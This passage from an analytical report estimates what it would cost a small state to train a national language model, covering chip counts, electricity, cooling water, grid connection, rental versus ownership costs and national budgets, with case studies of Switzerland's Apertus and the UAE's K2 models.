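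The right limit for a small state depends on how quickly it learns of better methods and whether it owns or rents its chips. At the sixfold yearly saving estimated for frontier developers, the formula gives less than six months. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han found for public methods, it gives almost 13. If a state already owns a machine and has no better use for it, waiting brings better methods but no better hardware, and the limit becomes 11 months at the threefold rate and 19 at the 1.9-fold rate. A state that rents chips has an incentive to train for less time because, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, it can wait for prices to fall and then rent a much larger cluster for a short time.

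*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, written during a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tests the argument on 95 past runs. The chips used were on average two and a half years old, and developers who responded to the author said they did not time their runs to get the most computation per dollar. The longest run lasted six months. The author concludes that the model is a poor description of how developers decide, although its upper limits remain plausible. In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that companies mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantage of releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

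This criticism is weaker when the argument is taken as advice to a government, because a ministry has fewer competitors to beat to market than a company and more reason to care about value for money. If it accepts a nine-month limit, the reference run requires at least 11,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, or about 33,000 at the rate Reflection achieved.

### The estimate for Brazil and Mexico

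In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) apply the trade-off between time and chips to two middle-income countries, Brazil and Mexico. Their target is a "strategically sufficient" model, below the frontier, that could support education, legal work and public administration. They assume that training it takes 3 × 10^24 operations (3,000 zettaFLOP), similar to the amount used for DeepSeek-V3.

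The study compares Nvidia's H100 with the older A100 for runs of 90 and 150 days. Using the formula above with a utilisation of 55.2 per cent, it estimates that a run would need 350 H100s for 90 days or 210 for 150 days, compared with about 2,240 A100s for 90 days or about 1,340 for 150 days. The estimated total cost is $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s, nearly all of it for hardware.

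Malagon and colleagues check each option against three limits: 50,000 chips, based on American export rules; 10 megawatts of power, above which a city site usually needs its own substation; and $52 million, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican internet programme. All four options fall within these limits. They conclude that middle-income countries can afford to train useful models, that newer chips are cheaper, and that governments should treat the length of a training run as a policy tool.

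The H100 estimates are too low by a factor of nearly four. The study multiplies 55.2 per cent by the H100's 8-bit peak speed, so it credits each chip with 1.1 petaFLOPS. ByteDance's engineers did measure 55.2 per cent, but on older chips that have no 8-bit floating-point mode, and with a model that was not a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed at these precisions but slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours. Ninety days have 2,160 hours:

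2,788,000 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 1,290 chips

That compares with 350 chips in the study. Over 150 days, the same chip-hours require about 770 chips, compared with the study's 210. DeepSeek's chips averaged 0.34 petaFLOPS each during pretraining, close to the 0.37 that NVIDIA's engineers later measured on H100s, so DeepSeek was probably not unusually wasteful. Its chip-hour count also excludes earlier research and trial runs.

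With the larger cluster, the 90-day H100 option would cost around $50 million, close to the study's ceiling. It would also draw about 1.5 megawatts by the study's method, more than the single megawatt that Malagon and colleagues consider easy to connect in an urban industrial park. The H100's advantage would also be smaller than the study suggests. The study lists it as more than six times as fast as an A100, but that figure compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed. With both chips in 16-bit format, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast and, at the study's prices, 2.75 times as expensive. At equal utilisation, H100s would then save only about an eighth of the hardware cost.

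In the study's text, the 150-day run is also the one that needs 350 H100s, but the formula gives that number for the 90-day run. The peak load of 0.41 megawatts, which the text also lists for the longer run, fits 350 chips, so both figures appear to belong to the 90-day run. The cost formula adds a 16 per cent import duty in Brazil, but the hardware costs in the results are practically the same for both countries.

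The study's general claim still holds after these corrections. Many middle-income countries could acquire a cluster of 1,300 H100s, which could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in three months if the team is as good as DeepSeek's. The reference run would need more than twenty times as many chips for about as long.

### Electricity

The power that existing sites draw is a better guide to electricity needs than the chips' own ratings, because it includes the servers, memory and network equipment around the chips. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* reproduces Epoch AI's figures for eleven sites in early 2026. Eight of the ten American sites needed 1.0 to 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The other two, both Google's, needed 2.3 and 3.1, and Alibaba's site in China needed 2.8.

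Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives later figures for the five largest sites, where the computing equipment alone draws 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, which brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.9 kilowatts. The reference run's 29,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 30 to 55 megawatts. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size needs 1 to 2 megawatts, and one of Grok 4's size needs 145 to 275. At Reflection's rate of work, the reference run would need 90 megawatts or more.

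The lower figures assume an efficient building and recent chips. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) start from the 10.2-kilowatt maximum rating of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server. They multiply this by 1.2 for a new, large data centre and by 1.8 for an ordinary one in a hot climate. On that basis, 29,000 actual H100s would take 44 megawatts in the new data centre and 66 in the ordinary one.

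Epoch AI compares a site of just under 50 megawatts to a small city such as Albany, New York. The reference run would take about one per cent of Kenya's generating capacity, which Syed and colleagues put at roughly 5,000 megawatts. It would equal 6 to 11 per cent of peak demand on a national grid that peaks at 500 megawatts, and 15 to 28 per cent on one that peaks at 200 megawatts. A very small state might have to build a power station along with the data centre.

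The load also changes abruptly. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their power use at once, such as when they all waited for the software to save its progress or when the job stopped. A large grid can absorb a swing of several tens of megawatts, but on a 500-megawatt grid the same swing would resemble the sudden loss of a power station or of a town's demand. The operator would need batteries or other fast reserves, or an agreement with the developer to smooth the load.

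Problems with the power supply can also disrupt training. Reflection had several power failures that disabled all its chips at once. Syed and colleagues report that Bangladesh's grid reaches nearly everyone but remains unreliable, and that the government's AI policy calls for buying chips centrally without specifying how the grid will power them. Diesel generators can cover gaps in supply, but they can emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest national grids.

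If the reference run used H100 servers, they would consume about 88,000 megawatt-hours over 100 days at full load. In the frontier scenario in the study by Syed and colleagues, 25,000 chips running for 90 days use somewhat less, 68,850 megawatt-hours. The emissions depend mainly on how the country generates its electricity. In an efficient building, the reference run would cause about 74,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on Bangladesh's grid, which relies heavily on gas and coal, and about 10,000 tonnes on Kenya's, which uses mostly geothermal, hydroelectric and wind power.

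### Cooling water and grid connection

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and many data centres remove it by evaporating water. The amount of water varies greatly with the climate and the cooling system. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 H100s in the United Arab Emirates would evaporate 34.3 million litres a year, enough to supply 940 people with 100 litres a day. Immersing the servers in a cooling liquid would reduce this to 0.57 million litres. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* gives an average for specialised AI data centres of 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, about a fifth of the rate estimated for the Emirati cluster without immersion.

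For the reference run, these rates give about 4 million litres of water with immersion cooling, 54 million at the average for AI data centres and 265 million with evaporative cooling in the Emirates. The largest amount would supply 27,000 people with 100 litres a day each throughout the run. That is little for most countries, and less than 0.2 per cent of what India's data centres used in 2024. It could still be too much for a dry district that shares one aquifer with farmers, or for a state that has to use more electricity to desalinate the water. The problem in Bangladesh is flooding, which covers more than a fifth of the land in an average year and makes a safe site hard to find.

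Syed and colleagues argue that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once, but their own estimates suggest that the conflict is less rigid. For the same computation, water use in the Emirates varies sixtyfold with the cooling method, and emissions differ sevenfold between the Kenyan and Bangladeshi grids. A government can avoid much of the damage if it has a good site and clean power to spare. Spare power is the harder condition to meet, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where 600 million people have no electricity.

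Connecting the site to the grid may take longer than training the model. In the areas of Brazil and Mexico that Malagon and colleagues examined, loads above 1 megawatt often require stronger transformers and additional supply lines, and sometimes an environmental assessment. Above 10 megawatts, a site typically needs its own substation and further work on the grid. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would draw between 1 and 10 megawatts, while the reference run would draw at least 30 megawatts.

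Large AI sites take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Those projects are much bigger than a 50-megawatt building, and most are by experienced American companies. The smaller building is simpler, but a country without a spare high-voltage line nearby may have to wait for one before it can switch the machine on.

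A grid connection keeps its value much longer than the chips do. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents, with computing equipment that drew 237 megawatts. Epoch AI expects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would then fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, and the equipment for the reference run would draw about 13 megawatts. A state that expects to wait two or three years for power should therefore apply for the connection first and order the chips as late as it can.

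## What the machine and the project cost

The cost of a run depends on what the developer counts. Renting chips for the length of the reference run would cost about $205 million. If the developer buys the chips and counts only the share of their working life that the run uses, the amortised cost is about $55–125 million. Counting the whole purchase, including the building and its connections, brings the cost to about $0.9–1.6 billion. Claims about what a model "cost" often use one of these figures without specifying which.

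### Renting the chips for one run

The reference run's 29,000 H100s would work for about 69.4 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of one chip's time. The financial news site EconoTimes gives an H100 rent of $2.95 an hour for late November in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026):

69.4 million × $2.95 ≈ $205 million

Other measures give somewhat different results. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second.

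Older budgets often assume falling rents, which was reasonable until 2025. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists a price of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 by July 2025. The index has barely moved since, while the contract price of an H100 has risen from between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to demand for Anthropic's Claude and open models such as Kimi, and to demand from newly funded laboratories. A budget based on $2 an hour, realistic a year ago, would come to $140 million.

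Newer chips don't currently make this job cheaper. Nvidia's B300 rents for $10.85 an hour. If it does the work of 2.5 H100s, as the newest chips at Abilene do, that is $4.34 for the work one H100 does in an hour. The H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more memory, rents for $6.88 an hour. Renters are evidently paying for the memory, which matters more for running models than for training them.

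A government might not find 29,000 connected chips at the listed price. SemiAnalysis marked part of the H100 market as sold out from February to April 2026. Its prices for contracts of three months or more also assume that the customer pays a quarter of the total in advance, which would be about $50 million here. One deal suggests how high rents can go. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. That is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour, and at that rate the reference run would cost about $400 million.

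### The share of the hardware that a run uses up

An owner pays for chips once and uses them for years. To express the purchase as a yearly cost, analysts multiply it by a capital recovery factor, the constant yearly payment that would repay each dollar with interest over the equipment's life:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings in its cost model of a typical one-gigawatt American site with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The site costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes.

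Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents and puts its power, including its share of the other equipment, at 2.09 kilowatts. The reference run's 29,000 H100-equivalents would then draw about 24 megawatts:

24 × $8.5 million × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ $56 million

The cost of the run depends heavily on how long the servers are assumed to last. It is about $85 million if they last three years and $46 million if they last seven. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt. The run would cost about $125 million on those older, less efficient chips.

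At today's rents, renting the machine for 100 days costs as much as owning it for a year on the terms a large American cloud company gets. The difference covers the owner's profit and the risk that chips sit idle, and at the moment it also reflects scarcity. A state that could keep its machine busy for most of the year would save money by owning it, even if it paid considerably more than an American company for hardware and loans. But the annual cost of ownership spreads the purchase price over the chips' whole life, on the assumption that they stay in use. A government that trained one model and then left the machine idle would have spent the whole purchase price on that model.

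### Buying the whole site

*The finances of AI*, Epoch AI's overview of the industry's spending, puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. With GB200 chips, the upfront cost is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* reproduces Epoch AI's estimates for actual sites, which give the same figure for Abilene and between $31,000 and $55,000 for eight of the ten American sites. At those prices, the reference run's machine would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.6 billion.

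Two Google sites are above that range, at $74,000 and $99,000. At the higher figure the machine would cost $2.9 billion, but that figure is probably a poor guide to what a new buyer would pay. For eight of the eleven sites listed, including Alibaba's in China, the capital cost is almost exactly $32 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI appears to have calculated it from the site's power. This method makes a site look more expensive per H100-equivalent if its chips use more electricity for the same computing power, whatever its owner paid.

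Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment, according to *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026). That is at most $80,000 per chip, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent if each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. A small country may therefore be able to buy chips at close to American prices, at least when it orders more than the reference run requires.

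### Why the final run is the smaller part

Developers use most of their research computing to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models that they never release. The final training runs, which produce the released models, take a smaller share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how the spending divides at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of its released models. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

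| Company and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies' totals come from their accounts, but the costs of their final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu converted the number of operations used to train each released model into GPU-hours and multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning, and matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later. The margins of error are wide. Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without the Hailuo family the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total also excludes hardware the company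 owns.

The shares are of spending, so they reflect how long chips were in use, not how many operations they performed. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting waste more chip time in experiments than in final runs. This matters little for a budget, because the owner or renter pays for idle chips too.

Answering users' requests, known as inference, takes another large part of the computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on press reports of the company's finances. At Z.ai, which had far fewer paying customers, inference took only about 5 per cent of the computing bill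 in the first half of 2025. A national laboratory's inference share would probably start out closer to Z.ai's.

According to the same breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, or 15 per cent of its expenses, and Z.ai spent $72 million in six months, or 23 per cent. Both figures include payments in shares. For Anthropic, the breakdown gives only a combined amount for staff and everything else, which was $2.9 billion, or 30 per cent of its spending. Computing is the largest expense at all three companies, but salaries are also a significant one.

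### The bill for a whole project

Applying these ratios to the reference run gives a rough budget for a state that rents everything. The low estimate uses MiniMax's share for final runs and its annual staff bill. The high estimate uses OpenAI's share and Z.ai's staff bill.

| Item | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 205 | 205 |
| Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data | 700 | 1,930 |
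| Staff for one year | 64 | 144 |
| Total | 970 | 2,280 |

The second row is the least certain. Each company's ratio covers all the models it released in a year, and a state that wanted only one model might experiment less. If it spent no more on experiments than on the final run, the total would fall to about $475 million, but that would require a team that already knew which methods worked.

A government that owns the machine could use it for experiments when it isn't doing the final training run. A cluster that completes the reference run in 100 days could do the equivalent of 3.65 such runs in a year. At MiniMax's ratio, a project needs about 15 months of the machine's time for each finished model, and at OpenAI's it needs nearly three years. On Epoch AI's cost model, the machine costs about $205 million a year, or $310 million if the owner replaces the servers after three years to keep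 up with newer hardware. With staff, the programme costs $270–460 million a year. The government would also have to find the $0.9–1.6 billion for the machine at the start, long before it had a model.

That yearly cost buys runs of a constant size, but the cost of frontier runs is rising. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues that put this growth at two to three and a half times a year. More recent data suggest that the lower end is closer. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to show that the amortised cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly doubled each year. After two years, a programme that kept its place relative to the leaders would cost $1.1–1.8 billion a year at the lower growth rate and $3.3–5.6 billion at the higher one.

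The Chinese companies' total spending is a useful check on these sums. At the rate shown in their 2025 accounts, MiniMax was spending about $420 million a year and Z.ai about $620 million, including marketing, administration and the cost of serving customers. Their revenue, $53 million in nine months for MiniMax and $27 million in six months for Z.ai, covered only a small part of this. A ministry that planned to recover its costs by selling access to a national model could face a similar shortfall.

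### Against three national budgets

Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore all have ambitious digital policies, but in 2024 Rwanda's GDP was about $14 billion, Estonia's $43 billion and Singapore's $550 billion. Estonia and Singapore aim to spend around 1 per cent of GDP on publicly funded research. At that share, which is a generous assumption for Rwanda, the three countries would have annual public research budgets of roughly $140 million, $430 million and $5.5 billion.

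| Cost as a share of GDP | Rwanda | Estonia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only, rented ($205 million) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Whole project, rented ($1.0–2.3 billion) | 7–16% | 2.3–5.3% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Buying the machine ($0.9–1.6 billion) | 6–11% | 2.1–3.7% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Own machine and staff, per year ($270–460 million) | 1.9–3.3% | 0.6–1.1% | 0.05–0.08% |

The final run alone would cost Rwanda more than its yearly research budget. Estonia could rent the chips for that run with half of its state research budget for a year, but the whole project would take two to five years of that budget. If Estonia built a machine instead, the machine alone would cost between three fifths and all of the budget each year. Governments in this position would have to pool their money with others or choose a less ambitious project.

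Singapore could afford the reference run. A machine and a team would take 5 to 8 per cent of its public research budget each year, comparable to a major national programme. But if Singapore tried to keep pace with the leaders, the programme could absorb the entire research budget within about two years at the faster rate of growth. The leading companies also borrow on a scale that few small states could match. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025. That debt is larger than Estonia's whole economy, and Anthropic's sales were then running at less than $9 billion a year.

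Many more countries could afford a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took 2.79 million GPU-hours and would cost about $8 million at the current H100 rent. Adding experiments in the same proportions as before would bring the computing cost to $36–86 million, less than the corresponding company spends on staff in a year. The total comes to $100–230 million, and a smaller team would reduce it considerably. Staff are the largest expense at this scale, so a government would be wrong to budget mainly for chips.

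### Whether cheap electricity closes the gap

Cheap power would do little to make up for a lack of money, though countries with hydroelectric dams, gas or plenty of sun often hope it will. In an efficient building, the reference run on H100 servers would use about 106,000 megawatt-hours. That electricity would cost less than $9 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American price in Epoch AI's cost model. Free power would take only about 4 per cent off the price of renting the chips.

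Lokshin reaches a similar conclusion from a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, each country produces computing from electricity, hardware and buildings, up to its capacity, and can sell it abroad. Distance adds to the cost because answers take longer to arrive, and distrust between governments works like a tariff that differs for each pair of countries. Lokshin also corrects for energy subsidies, which can make a country's computing look cheaper than it is.

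Hardware accounts for about 90 per cent of the cost of computing, and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has just 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries but rank in the middle on cost.

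Interest rates affect costs more than electricity prices do, so a loan guarantee from a development bank could be worth more than a new dam to a country with high borrowing costs. Lokshin calculates that a developing-country operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points above that of a large American cloud company pays about $0.29 more per GPU-hour, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For 29,000 chips running for a full year, the extra financing would cost $74 million, compared with about $18 million for the electricity spread.

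The study is about exports. When Lokshin adds distrust to the model, several low-cost countries lose nearly all their potential sales to customers in rich OECD countries, but a government that wants computing for its own use doesn't have to win foreign customers' trust. It still has to borrow and to secure reliable power contracts, and Lokshin considers credible institutions a tighter constraint than the price of electricity. Because costs vary little between countries, expensive power does not rule out countries like Singapore and Estonia.

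### What money buys only in part

Inexperience also raises the cost. The $205 million for the final run assumes 40 per cent utilisation. At the 13 per cent that Reflection achieved overall on its first large model, the same operations would take about 214 million GPU-hours and cost $630 million. The extra $425 million is more than six times MiniMax's yearly staff bill, so a few engineers who know how to keep a large cluster working could save many times their salaries.

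Hiring them is difficult because the leading companies can afford to pay so much. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, both more than any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest listed firms. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them industry-leading computing power. Few ministries could match the salaries, and none of the three governments above could match the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski list control over where talented people work among the forms of sovereignty that states with little existing capability cannot achieve.

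In theory, a follower should need less of this expertise, because it can learn which ideas work by reading the leaders' papers, hearing rumours, studying how their models behave or training on the outputs. It should then spend relatively more on final runs and less on experiments. In Denain and Wu's data, MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not, since its share for final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion, because the data cover only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

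In a separate analysis, Epoch AI is more sceptical that laggards can keep up. Even with everything they can copy, MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Large laboratories also copy, by reading the academic literature and studying open models. Researchers move in both directions between smaller employers and OpenAI, so a state may lose the people it has trained well to employers elsewhere.

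The record of well-funded companies supports this caution. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory could use about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 34 times what the reference run needs, but in May 2026 Epoch still described Meta as trying to catch up. xAI had about 615,000 and did not pull clearly ahead with Grok 4. It has since leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, though this may simply have been good business, since the lease brings in up to $15 billion a year for a site that cost an estimated $13 billion to build.

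Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 per cent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, and a year later it had the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison. Better methods can evidently make up for a gap of that size. But Anthropic's budget was still nearly half of Rwanda's GDP, and these cases give no evidence that better methods could make up for a hundredfold gap.

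## What smaller states have trained so far

Several smaller states have built public computing clusters and trained language models from scratch, so the calculations can be checked against real projects. Training the largest model described here took about 7 per cent of the reference run's 100,000 zettaFLOP, though the developers of these models often had goals other than reaching the frontier.

### The public machines

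Raffel (2026), in *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, counted about 80 GPU clusters that researchers can apply to use. He added up the 16-bit speed of each country's clusters and plotted the total against GDP. Bigger economies mostly have more computing power, but five countries are well above the trend: the United States, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Finland. The two small countries are there because of one machine each, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland, which the European Union partly funded. Raffel warns that some figures were hard to determine and that he may have missed clusters. The pattern was much the same when he counted chips or memory instead of speed.

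He also considered what Canada, which sits on the trend line, could do with the C$980 million it has set aside for public computing. At about C$100,000 per chip, including the rest of the system, the money would buy roughly 10,000 Nvidia B200s. South Korea says it is installing 50,000 GPUs for its public sector.

The count leaves out commercial clusters, although governments use some of those too. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes a cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the same generation as the B200. The project's budget is $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 per chip, so it must cover much more than the chips.

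| Machine | Chips | Peak speed (zettaFLOPS) | Reference run at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | 0.011 | 270 days |
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | 4,000 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 0.009 | 320 days |
| Canada, if it builds one cluster | 10,000 B200s | 0.0225 | 130 days |
| South Korea's planned public GPUs | 50,000, counted as H100s | 0.05 | 58 days |

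These times assume that every chip works on one job. South Korea's 50,000 chips would have to be in one place for that, and a national research cluster normally has hundreds of other users. Alps is the best machine for testing the assumption, because a Swiss team has trained a large model on it and published the training speed.

### Switzerland's Apertus

The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both use all their parameters for every token. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger one on 15 trillion tokens took 6,740 zettaFLOP, a little more than the 6,300 that the formula gives. The main run used between 2,048 and 4,096 of Alps's GH200 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, and took around 6 million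 GPU-hours. Renting that many H100-hours would now cost about $18 million, excluding staff, experiments and the time lost to early failures.

When 4,096 chips were running, each processed 723 tokens a second, equivalent to 0.32 petaFLOPS, or about a third of its peak speed. If all of Alps could sustain that speed, it would finish the reference run in 11 months. With overheads included, the team expects that repeating the Apertus run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, although 6 million GPU-hours would fill only 61 days. At that rate the chips average 21 per cent of their peak speed, and the reference run would occupy all of Alps for 17 months. The part of Alps set up for machine learning during the Apertus runs, about 6,000 chips, would need two and a half years. All of these times exceed Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months for a worthwhile run.

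The electricity figures fit the earlier estimates better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the chips' consumption at 5,000 megawatt-hours. Scaled up to the reference run, that is 74,000 megawatt-hours, compared with the 88,000 calculated earlier for complete servers.

Part of the lost time came from using a scientific supercomputer for a new kind of job. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how training speed fluctuated until engineers moved the text from shared hard disks to flash storage. A fault in the GPU driver slowed some processors unpredictably, and another in the operating system crashed whole servers. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours (one node is a server with four chips), but it strained the storage so much that other users temporarily had trouble accessing their files.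 When researchers checked which websites had opted out of AI training, they sent so many requests that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. The centre had specialists who could handle these problems, and engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine, co-wrote the paper. A country that buys a cluster without such people would probably lose more time than the Swiss did.

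The developers of Apertus wanted a model that others could inspect completely, not one that matched the best commercial models, so they published the training data recipes, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. They left out websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, and applied refusals from January 2025 to copies of the sites made years earlier. They also changed the training objective to stop the model from reproducing its training text verbatim, and found that this worked even for passages repeated 128 times in training. The training text covers 1,811 languages, including Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English.

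Apertus has done fairly well by those aims. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, which is particularly useful to the migration office because its files are confidential and arrive in many languages. That service runs on an adapted version of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. By the formula, this model took about 720 zettaFLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the reference run. A government that mainly needs confidential translation may not need a larger model.

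On its developers' own published tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried Apertus in a search tool for citizens, has not used it for clients because its answers stray too often from the documents they are meant to draw on. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, the company behind Ticino's translation service, estimates that the first version of Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His company earns money from Apertus, so he has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

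A shortage of operations can't explain all of that gap. DeepSeek-V3 took half as many, came out nine months earlier and was better than GPT-4. The rules about data probably account for some of the difference. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that full openness rules out some data and that performance suffers. CSCS (2026) reports that version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and audio and reasons better, but that it extends the first model and isn't a new one. Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at tasks that take several steps. The next full version is due in 2027.

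### The United Arab Emirates

Money was less of a constraint in the Emirates. By CNAS's count, the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed for sovereign AI. Yet K2-V2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released in December 2025, is almost exactly the size of Apertus. It has 70 billion parameters, all active, according to *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report by the university's K2 Team. The team used a cluster of Nvidia H200s to train it on 12.25 trillion tokens and then on another 2.7 trillion of more specialised text. By the formula, training took 6,300 zettaFLOP, the same as for Apertus.

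The K2 Team reports that K2-V2 outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model of about the same size, and comes close to the larger Qwen3-235B. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved nearly half the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition when given a simple prompt. To build this ability, the team collected over 250 million mathematical problems, had existing open models write out solutions, and trained K2-V2 on the reasoning. Only about 2 per cent of the main training text was Arabic.

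Comparing Apertus with K2-V2 is about as close to a controlled comparison as national projects offer, but it is imperfect. K2-V2 came three months later, its developers chose which tests to report, and tests of mathematics and reasoning favour models trained on the kind of data they had added. A test of Romansh would presumably favour Apertus. Still, two public institutions used the same number of operations and got models with very different strengths, so the choice of training text clearly mattered a great deal. K2-V2 was not a frontier model either, since Qwen2.5-72B was by then more than a year old.

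In September 2026 the university released a successor, K2 Horizon, in six sizes from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (بيومي, *«جامعة محمد بن زايد» تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للعالم*, 2026). It again published the training data and code (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). The largest version is a mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters, so each token takes a third of the arithmetic that K2-V2 needed. Pretraining it would cross the European threshold of 10,000 zettaFLOP only after 72 trillion tokens, twice as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

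K2 Horizon scored 47 points on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). But in December it still trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and so was more than three months behind the best closed models.

### South Korea

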